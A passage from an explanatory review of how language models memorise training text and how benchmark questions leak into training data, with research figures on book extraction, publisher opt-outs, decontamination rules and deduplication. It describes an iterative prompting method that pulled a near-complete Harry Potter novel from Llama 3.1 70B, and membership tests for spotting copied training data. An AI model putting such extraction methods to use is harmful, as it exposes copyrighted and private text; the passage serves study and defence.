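As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

An auditor would probably list Books3 as one source, because its books have no URLs. If a source's share determined memorisation, the books should have had similar coverage within a given model. In Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 0% to 96%:

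| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 2.6% | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 1.5% | 12.5% | 88.8% | 26.9% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9% | 56.9% | 84.2% | 27.3% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.1% | 0.6% | 76.1% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.7% | 2.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 0.1% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
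| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The first two columns also allow a rough test of whether a source's share of the corpus affects memorisation, because both models trained on Books3 but in corpora of very different sizes. Books3 makes up about 12% of the text in The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, according to The Pile's builders. At about 100,000 tokens per book, roughly the length of the first *Harry Potter*, Books3 has around 20 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Its share of Pythia's corpus was therefore dozens of times larger, unless Meta repeated it many times. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model than Pythia 12B, memorised far more of the famous books. Both models memorised almost nothing from little-known books such as *Sandman Slim*.

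A source's share of the corpus can't explain that pattern, but copies of the books outside Books3 could, because famous books have more such copies and a larger corpus would contain more of them. The comparison isn't controlled, because Llama 3's training data also included books from LibGen, another pirate library, and the two developers trained their models differently.

Averages don't show this variation. Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from 12,000 Books3 books and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages.

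### Which books came out almost whole

Eight of the 200 books have coverage above 80% in Llama 3.1 70B. They are three *Harry Potter* novels, *On Liberty*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Frankenstein* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. High coverage means the model can reproduce a book in pieces when each piece is prompted with the real text that comes before it. It doesn't mean that anyone could get the whole book in one go.

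Cooper and colleagues extracted a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a single starting prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and they fed its output back as the next prompt. After that, they intervened only to insert a heading such as "CHAPTER THREE" whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The copy had a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the Books3 version, where 1 is a perfect match.

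The same program reproduced about the first 68% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations" from its opening sentence. With *Sandman Slim*, it produced an invented story about the novel's hero and then began repeating itself.

A book with a low score may still be extractable. Prompting the model with 800 tokens instead of 50 raised its coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. *This Is How You Lose Her*, by Junot Díaz, stayed far less extractable even with the longer prompts.

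### Why some books and not others

Researchers suspected early on that copies on the web were responsible for memorisation. For *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Cramer and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in missing character names in passages from novels. The models were more accurate on books whose passages appeared more often on the web. Recalling a name is weaker evidence of memorisation than reproducing text verbatim.

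The later work on Books3 supports the same explanation with verbatim text. The seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers left whole copyrighted books out of its training data, could still reproduce four short stretches of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These include passages the book quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

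The Books3 copy of *Harry Potter* has British spelling and the publisher's 2004 revision of Hagrid's line about a motorbike. When the model regenerated the book, it used American spelling and always produced the line from before the revision. It must therefore have learned from at least one other copy, which seems to have influenced it more than the Books3 copy did.

Coates's books suggest something similar. Llama 3.1 70B has coverage of 14% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for *The Water Dancer* and 0% for *The Beautiful Struggle*. Much of the memorised text in the first book is in "The Case for Reparations", which *The Atlantic* published online in 2014. All three books have the same author and are in the same collection, but this essay was also freely available on the web.

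Four of the eight most memorised books are long out of copyright, so anyone can put them online. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is also out of copyright in many countries. Popularity alone is a poorer guide to memorisation. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Gone Girl* and *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* were major bestsellers, but none has coverage above 3%. Perhaps people rarely quote or repost these novels, but nobody has counted the web copies of all 200 books.

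The number of copies on the web can't fully explain memorisation, because models of similar size differ too much on the same book. Coverage of *Ulysses* was 1.6% in Llama 1 65B, 10.1% in Llama 2 70B and 76.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, and the novel's popularity can't have grown that much between 2023 and 2024. Better models don't always memorise more, either. Qwen 2.5 72B predicts text better on average than Llama 3.1 70B and scores higher on benchmarks, but it has memorised much less of nearly every famous book. Cooper and colleagues say they don't know exactly why Llama 3 memorised so much, and doubt that a small number of duplicates could explain it. Meta may have repeated some of its book data, but it has not published enough about its training mix for anyone to check.

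### Removing a newspaper's website

News publishers can try to keep their text out of training data by listing unwanted crawlers in their website's robots.txt file. Many large publishers have blocked AI companies' crawlers since mid-2023. Common Crawl obeys these instructions only when it crawls, so pages it collected before a publisher opted out stay in its older snapshots and in the corpora made from them.

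*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a developer removes those pages. It compares the original FineWeb-Edu with a version that excludes every website that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including nytimes.com. Removing these websites cut the number of tokens by 8%.

They then counted documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a page from a given website:

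| Website | Matching documents, original corpus | Matching documents, after opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing the opted-out websites reduced the proportion of documents with *New York Times* text by only a quarter. If the number of documents fell by 8%, as the number of tokens did, more than two-thirds of the matching documents remained. Those removed include the newspaper's own pages. When the researchers read some of the remaining matches, they found many republished articles, such as a personal blog's copy of a *Times* report about a Google laboratory.

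A match doesn't always mean that the other website copied the publisher. Much of the text on medicalxpress.com is republished from universities and news agencies. Some of the Stack Exchange matches are quotations, including one from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would be just as common in the corpus without Stack Exchange.

The next step was to test whether removing the websites reduced memorisation. Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version. A third model trained on a version that also left out 1,158 news websites. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and measured the longest stretch of text that its continuation shared with the real article. They also tested whether the models could pick the true continuation of an excerpt from four options, and answer factual questions based on the articles:

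| Training data | Longest shared stretch | Correct continuation chosen | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 23.1 | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Opted-out websites removed | 21.3 | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Other news websites removed too | 21.1 | 48.9% | 27.3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that respecting opt-outs reduces verbatim memorisation. The effect is in the expected direction and also appeared with prompts of 128 and 512 tokens, but it is very small. The match lengths are probably in characters, which would mean that even the model trained on the original corpus matched only about four words in a row. Each of the two question sets has 1,000 items, so differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

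The experiment can't show how much memorisation came from the newspaper's own website, because the filter removed every opted-out site at once. It also has no comparison with articles that none of the models could have been trained on. A model trained on more journalism should be better at predicting common phrases in any news article, including a new one, which could account for some or all of the difference. The filtered corpus has 4.5 trillion tokens, so a run of 100 billion covers only about 2% of it. Unless that 2% was chosen to include the tested articles, the first model probably wasn't trained on the nytimes.com copies of most of them.

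Another comparison casts doubt on a simple link between a publisher's website and memorisation. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 90 billion tokens without the opted-out websites, then restored the largest opted-out news sites for the last 10 billion. The longest shared stretch was 21.3, the same as without them. Hubble found that models remember late text best, so an effect had a good chance of appearing here. But the models are small, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and the ten restored sites contribute only about a billion tokens to the whole corpus.

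Leaving out the opted-out websites had little effect on general ability. The average score on ten standard benchmarks was 42.8 without them and 42.5 with them. The opted-out medical websites were an exception. Restoring them near the end of a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens raised the score on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. The results for news are consistent with republication, since an article's facts, like its wording, often appear elsewhere.

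### What a domain ranking is good for

A publisher can use a domain ranking to see how much of a corpus came directly from its own website. This helps in negotiating payment or checking whether a developer has respected an opt-out. It also gives a rough idea of how many of the publisher's passages have at least the small chance of being memorised that applies to text seen once. But the ranking can't identify which articles a model might reproduce, and a low rank doesn't mean the risk is low if other websites copy the publisher's work.

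The difference may matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. If they are right, a publisher would need evidence about particular articles, which a high ranking would not provide. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about class actions, which generally require members to have a common injury. Their results differ so much between books, even by the same author, that a finding about one author's book is weak evidence about another's.

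A developer can use the ranking to decide where to look for repeated templates and which sources to cap. A better estimate of memorisation risk would be the share of each source's text that occurs more than a chosen number of times anywhere in the training mix, counting copies on other websites and any deliberate repetition. Two publishers with 1% of the tokens each could then get very different results. Removing the riskier publisher's website would remove only the copies hosted there.

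A source's share of the corpus may still have its own effect. A model trained on millions of articles from one newspaper may learn its style so well that it needs fewer copies to memorise a particular article. Or the articles may be so similar that learning one partly overwrites another. Hubble can't show whether share matters, because it varied the number of copies and not the size of the source.

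To test this directly, researchers could insert the same few thousand articles from one newspaper into several corpora, with the same number of copies in each. They would then add other, distinct articles from that newspaper until its share was 0.01% in one corpus, 0.1% in another and 1% in a third. If share itself affects memorisation, extraction of the original articles should change as the share grows. The researchers would also need to test the models on articles from the newspaper that none of them had seen, because a model that had only learned the newspaper's style would predict those better too.

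## How are test questions found in training data, and how much do they raise scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to estimate how well a model would do on other questions of the same kind. Many benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, so crawlers collect them. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or texts equivalent to them, are in the training data. Developers try to prevent this by removing matching texts before training, which is called decontamination. Both decontamination and auditing need a rule for deciding when a training document matches a test question.

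### The matching rules

Most rules look for a shared run of words or characters. For GPT-2, OpenAI counted how many of a test set's eight-word sequences also occurred in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used longer sequences:

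1. Put all text in lower case and ignore punctuation.
2. Choose a sequence length for each benchmark, normally between 8 and 13 words, depending on how short its shortest questions are.
3. Flag a question if any of its sequences of that length occurs in any training document.

Researchers call this 13-gram overlap, after the maximum length.

Brown and colleagues also tried to remove matches before training. Their filter cut out each matching 13-word sequence and a window of 200 characters around it. It ignored sequences that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. This exception would also spare a test question that appeared in more than 10 documents. A bug stopped the filter from working on long documents such as books, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again.

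For GPT-4, OpenAI compared characters instead of words. It removed all spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of the three occurred in the training data (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). This check can still find a question after a small edit. If one character in the middle of a 200-character question differs, a random string has about a one-in-three chance of including it, so the check misses the question only about 4% of the time. It would miss a question that had changes every few words.

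Elazar and colleagues used a stricter rule in the WIMBD audit. They split each test item into its input fields and counted it as contaminated only if a single training document contained all of them. For example, an item that asks whether one sentence follows from another has two fields, so a document with only one of the sentences doesn't count. The document didn't have to contain the answer, so they treat their results as an upper bound on exact contamination.

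### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose a reading test gives the sentence "The bridge opened in March 1932 after eight years of work by about 1,400 men" and asks, "How many years did the bridge take to build?" An encyclopedia article in the training data contains the same sentence. The sentence has 15 words and so contains three 13-word sequences, which means GPT-3's rule flags the question. This is a false alarm, because the test already supplies the sentence and the article doesn't contain the question.

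Now suppose the training data also includes a quiz page with the line "How long did workers need to finish the bridge? Eight years." A model could learn the answer from this page, but the rule misses the page because it shares no long sequence with the test. GPT-4's rule would also miss the quiz page, and it would wrongly flag the article if one of its random strings fell inside the sentence. WIMBD's rule doesn't flag the article, because the article lacks the question, but it misses the quiz page too.

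On reading tests, most of the matches in the GPT-3 check were false alarms of this kind. The rule flagged more than 90% of the questions in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every match that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the question and answer.

### Do models score higher on flagged questions?

The usual way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare a model's score on flagged questions with its score on the rest. These are some of the results for GPT-3:

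| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 60% | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 |

A large gap doesn't prove that the answers were in the training data. DROP's flags were false alarms, and Brown and colleagues think the few unflagged questions were of a different kind. PIQA came out after OpenAI had assembled the training data, so the data can't have included the test itself, only some of the web pages that the test's writers had used. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on PIQA's unflagged questions, so the flagged ones were probably easier.

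A small gap doesn't prove that the data was clean, either. LAMBADA had substantial genuine contamination, yet its two scores are less than a point apart.

Developers have nevertheless reached opposite conclusions from such comparisons. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. For Llama 3, Meta estimated gains of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

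The method is still in use, and its results still depend on the matching rule. *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes two small language models, measures the share of each question's tokens that lie in a matched sequence, then compares scores for questions above and below thresholds of 20% and 80%. The larger model's results on DROP showed a significant effect with 13-token sequences but none with 20-token sequences. The shorter sequences may just have matched more source passages, which is what GPT-3's matches on DROP turned out to be. With two models, two sequence lengths and several benchmarks, one significant result could also be due to chance.

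Retraining without the matching documents avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) does this for a method of choosing pretraining documents that had raised benchmark scores by 4.13 points over random selection. The paper removed every document that shared a 13-word sequence with a test question, 0.13% of a pool of 630 million, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch. The method's advantage fell only to 3.40 points. The paper concludes that contamination can't explain the gain, but the experiment rules out only word-for-word overlap, because the filter leaves reworded questions in place.

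### How many test questions are in the open corpora?

Elazar and colleagues searched The Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR for 82 test sets. They found that 15 of these had at least 5% of their items in one or more of the corpora. RedPajama had the most contamination. It contained more than half the items from eight of the 15, and every item from COPA, a test of cause and effect. The rate is the share of a test's items that appear in the corpus at least once, so a single uploaded copy of the test file is enough to produce a rate of 100%.

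Xu and colleagues used their compressed index to check 24 benchmarks against much larger corpora. They took a 50-character string starting at every word of a question and looked up each one. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in the corpus, and suspicious if 20% to 80% did. The table shows the percentage of dirty questions:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-Baseline | January 2025 snapshot | February 2025 snapshot |
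|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

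The rates can change greatly between snapshots only a month apart. SQuAD went from 2.7% to 33.0%, perhaps because the crawler happened to visit a few pages that hold much of the test set. The AIME contest has 30 questions, so its 10% rate means three questions were found. The older corpora contain none of its questions because they predate the contest.

Xu and colleagues then had a language model sort the dirty questions into four types:

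| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-Baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text (false alarm) | 3.1% | 1.0% | 3% |

In an example of the most common type, a web page contains an MMLU question about extending customers' credit from 30 to 60 days, with the same four options and the letter of the correct answer. Another page has a question about distances between galaxies but no answer. Very short questions cause false alarms. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" also occurs in an unrelated list of sentences.

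The share with question and answer is probably too high. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched only for the passage, which is what caused GPT-3's false alarms. Based on their rates and sample sizes, the reading tests SQuAD and CoQA supply about 29% of the dirty items in DCLM-Baseline. Only about 17% of all dirty items fall outside the table's first row, so the model must have put many reading passages in that row. Some of those pages may also contain the questions, but many are probably just copies of the source article.

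Audits of the same corpus can also disagree widely. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* flagged eight questions from ARC-Easy, the easier version of the school science test, in its pool of 630 million documents from DCLM. Xu and colleagues called 32.3% of ARC-Easy dirty in DCLM-Baseline. The audits used different pools and rules, but it is not obvious why either would cause such a large gap.

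### Reworded questions in Olmo 3's data

All these rules search for shared text, whereas *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, first published in February 2026 and later revised) searches for shared content. It defines a semantic duplicate of a test question as a training item that would teach a model enough to solve the question, however the item is worded. This includes more general problems with the same solution.

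They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers had already decontaminated it:

1. Compute embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, about 260 GB of text.
2. For each test question, find the training items with the most similar embeddings.
3. Have a language model judge up to 100 of these from each of five datasets.
4. Have a stronger model recheck every pair that the first one called a duplicate.

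Researchers found semantic duplicates in the training data for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming competitions. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

The MBPP figure is hard to doubt, because the single closest match was already a duplicate for 90% of its questions. For CodeForces that share was only 28%, and most of the 76% comes from matches further down the list. Some of these could be false matches, since a judge that wrongly accepted 1.4% of unrelated pairs would flag about 76% of problems after checking 100 pairs for each, even with no real duplicates. In a check on 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5%, which is too imprecise to rule out a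 1.4% error rate, although the recheck should have removed many errors. Other factors make the estimates too low, since 99% of the pretraining data was not searched and the judge missed many CodeForces problems that were special cases of a training item.

Standard decontamination would have removed very few of these duplicates:

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
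| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The figures are low partly because the Olmo team's filter had probably already removed the easiest matches. A search for copied wording also can't match two programs that do the same task with different code.

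The search also found exact copies of test questions in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its training. The data contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, and at least 70% of those that were four by four or larger. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. The score had risen more in the preceding stage, from 18% to 28.4%, though they found no copies in that stage's data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

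### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. The training examples included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. From MuSR, the researchers used the 250 murder mysteries, in which the model has to name the killer. They made semantic duplicates of these by writing new stories around the same clues, sometimes changing details that don't affect the answer.

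| Training data | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | – | 66.0% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR: new stories, same clues | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP: none | – | 46.4% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP: same task, different code | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model can't have memorised answers for the half it never saw, so it must have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Training on a duplicate of a particular question added almost nothing to that. For the unseen half, training on 125 new mysteries of the same kind might have worked just as well.

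Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the improvement did not extend to True Detective, another set of mysteries. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on True Detective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Exact copies of MBPP questions mainly raised scores on those same questions, while semantic duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 points on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy.

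A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. In the Olmo 3 data, about 4 in every 10,000 items were semantic duplicates of a given MBPP question. The researchers therefore took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After 10 passes over the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models were 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because training on clean data made the model worse.

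The 10 to 11 points do not estimate how much contamination has raised any model's MuSR score. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the duplicate rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common across the web. Applying that rate to all 125 mysteries at once makes murder mysteries 5% of the training examples. Both experiments also measure the effect of duplicates in fine-tuning, and the same duplicates could have a much smaller effect when scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens.

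### Test questions inserted during pretraining

Wei and colleagues inserted test questions into the Hubble models' pretraining data in randomised numbers of copies, as they did with the books and biographies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PIQA, HellaSwag and the trivia test PopQA. Multiple-choice tests such as PIQA and HellaSwag may be this sensitive because a slight change in probability can reverse the ranking of two options.

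The models mostly did no better on questions that weren't inserted into their training data, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag. They did worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, which asks which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Many WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. Models that had trained on one question in a pair did worse on the other than on unrelated unseen questions, presumably because they gave the memorised answer.

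The gains also depended on wording and format. When models trained on multiple-choice versions of WinoGrande questions were tested on fill-in-the-gap versions, more copies in the training data lowered accuracy. Training on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help the models answer the originals. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) likewise found that stronger pressure to memorise during training raised accuracy on questions inserted into the training data but barely changed it on unseen ones.

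This differs sharply from the fine-tuning results on MuSR. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test questions in pretraining is too little for a model to learn the task. Their insertions made up less than 0.1% of the pretraining data in total. In the more realistic fine-tuning experiment, the MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the data and came with worked solutions.

When a test requires a written solution, it takes many more copies in the training data to raise scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to 10 copies had little effect on scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum.

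Rewording the problems or changing their numbers brought scores back down to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. Using random sampling instead of greedy decoding cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can be enough to stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

The contamination in this experiment was very heavy. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have to contain about 145,000 copies of each problem to match that share.

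### Models can forget test questions

Bordt and colleagues measured how the effect of contamination depends on the length of training. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points and kept 10,000 others out. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularised it:

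| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Four copies of each test question in the training data are enough to raise a small model's score by 6 to 16 points. But most recent models train on much more data for their size. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data, 12 copies no longer had a measurable effect.

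In another run, all the copies were inserted early and training then continued on new, clean text. After five more Chinchilla-optimal amounts of this text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. But when the clean text was the same 100 million tokens repeated, the model still predicted the inserted questions better than unseen ones.

A larger model also lost most, but not all, of its gain from seeing test questions by the end of the experiment. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. They then continued the original training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About two points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

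Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, the fraction of an earlier update that is still in the parameters after $T$ more steps is

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, weight decay leaves 99.997% of an earlier update after one step and 5% after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo-7B has forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. These estimates are rough because an early update also influences later ones. They also caution that models may not forget random strings or personal details in the same way as benchmark questions.

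Later training can also bring back a contamination effect that seemed to have disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions in the first 2 billion. The contaminated models' advantage over clean models peaked and then shrank to almost nothing. When both versions were trained further on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no test items, the contaminated models again scored higher, by about 2 to 4 points in nearly every case.

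Those gaps are small, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. But the gaps appeared in both model families and for both mathematics and code, so chance is a less likely explanation. A developer who tests for contamination only at the end of pretraining could therefore miss it.

### When does a match count as cheating?

Whether a match is a problem depends on what the test is meant to measure. Brown and colleagues argue that having seen a reading test's source passage isn't cheating, since the model is given the passage anyway. A trivia test without passages measures what the model has learned from its training data, so it is legitimate for that data to include an article that contains the answer. A page with the test's own questions and answers is a problem, because the model can then score well without knowing much else about the subject.

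A practical check is to change the questions and see whether the gain remains. On MATH, the gain disappeared when the numbers changed, so those scores were not evidence of mathematical ability. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that after supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate worked solutions, contamination raised scores only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on similar tests they had not seen. These models seem to have learned something useful from the leaked questions, though perhaps part of this was just the prompt format.

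It is harder to judge how much scores rise when a model trains on questions of the same type as the test questions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that OpenAI deliberately included the official GSM8K and MATH training questions in GPT-4's training data. It advises readers to treat the GSM8K score as something between performance on an unfamiliar task and the result of training for the test.

Developers can also favour text that resembles a benchmark without copying any of it. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise web pages similar to the training questions of nine benchmarks, used it to help choose pretraining data, and evaluated its models on the same benchmarks. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9%, against 50.5% with DCLM's data, though other changes to the pipeline contributed to the gain. Rules against including test questions in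 training data don't forbid this, but pages selected this way are the most likely to contain reworded test questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may reasonably want to train on every common task, including murder mysteries. The score then measures how well the model solves mysteries like those in MuSR, not how well it reasons in general. They recommend reporting each score alongside one from a second benchmark that tests the same skill and on which the model performs well above chance. If only the first score rises, the model has probably learned that benchmark rather than the skill.

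## Does removing duplicates reduce memorisation, and what does it cost?

Removing duplicates greatly reduces how much training text a model copies into its output. The downsides are less clear. Removing more copies sometimes lowers benchmark scores, but leaving in some kinds of repetition can waste a large share of the training compute.

### Training with and without duplicates

The experiment that established the benefit dates from 2021. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. Each model went through its data about twice. The researchers then had each model generate 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token stretch copied exactly from the training data:

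| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Removing the repeated passages from C4 reduced models' copying of training text roughly tenfold and took out only about 7% of its tokens.

Deduplication did not eliminate memorisation. When prompted with the first 32 tokens of training documents that had near-duplicates, the original model produced a close copy of the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied more from these prompts than from those taken from unique documents. Some duplicates may have survived deduplication, or repeated text may be easier to predict.

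*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* reports a larger reduction. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from each of two models and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences that appeared. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 of them, and the model trained without repeated passages produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Lee and colleagues had trained both models, so this result differs from theirs only in the sampling and counting and isn't independent confirmation.

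The size of the drop makes sense because copying rises steeply with repetition. The models that Kandpal and colleagues tested generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Cutting 10 copies to one should therefore nearly eliminate a sequence from the output.

An attacker who wants training data also has to tell which parts of a model's output are copied. Kandpal and colleagues tried three membership tests for this, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Deduplication lowered the scores of two tests, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third, which checks whether the model predicts a text much better than GPT-2 does, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87, possibly because the few sequences that the deduplicated model still copied are unusual and easy to spot. Deduplication therefore leaves much less copied text to find, but an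 attacker using the third test can still identify it almost as well.

### Overlap with validation data

Duplicates also distort measurements of a model's quality. Developers hold back some documents as a validation set and check how well the model predicts them. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data for 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's. The sentence about wedding decorations that is repeated many times in C4's training data also occurs 61 times in its validation set.

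A model that has memorised its training data does well on such documents. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with near-duplicates in the training data and 23.6 on unique ones. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

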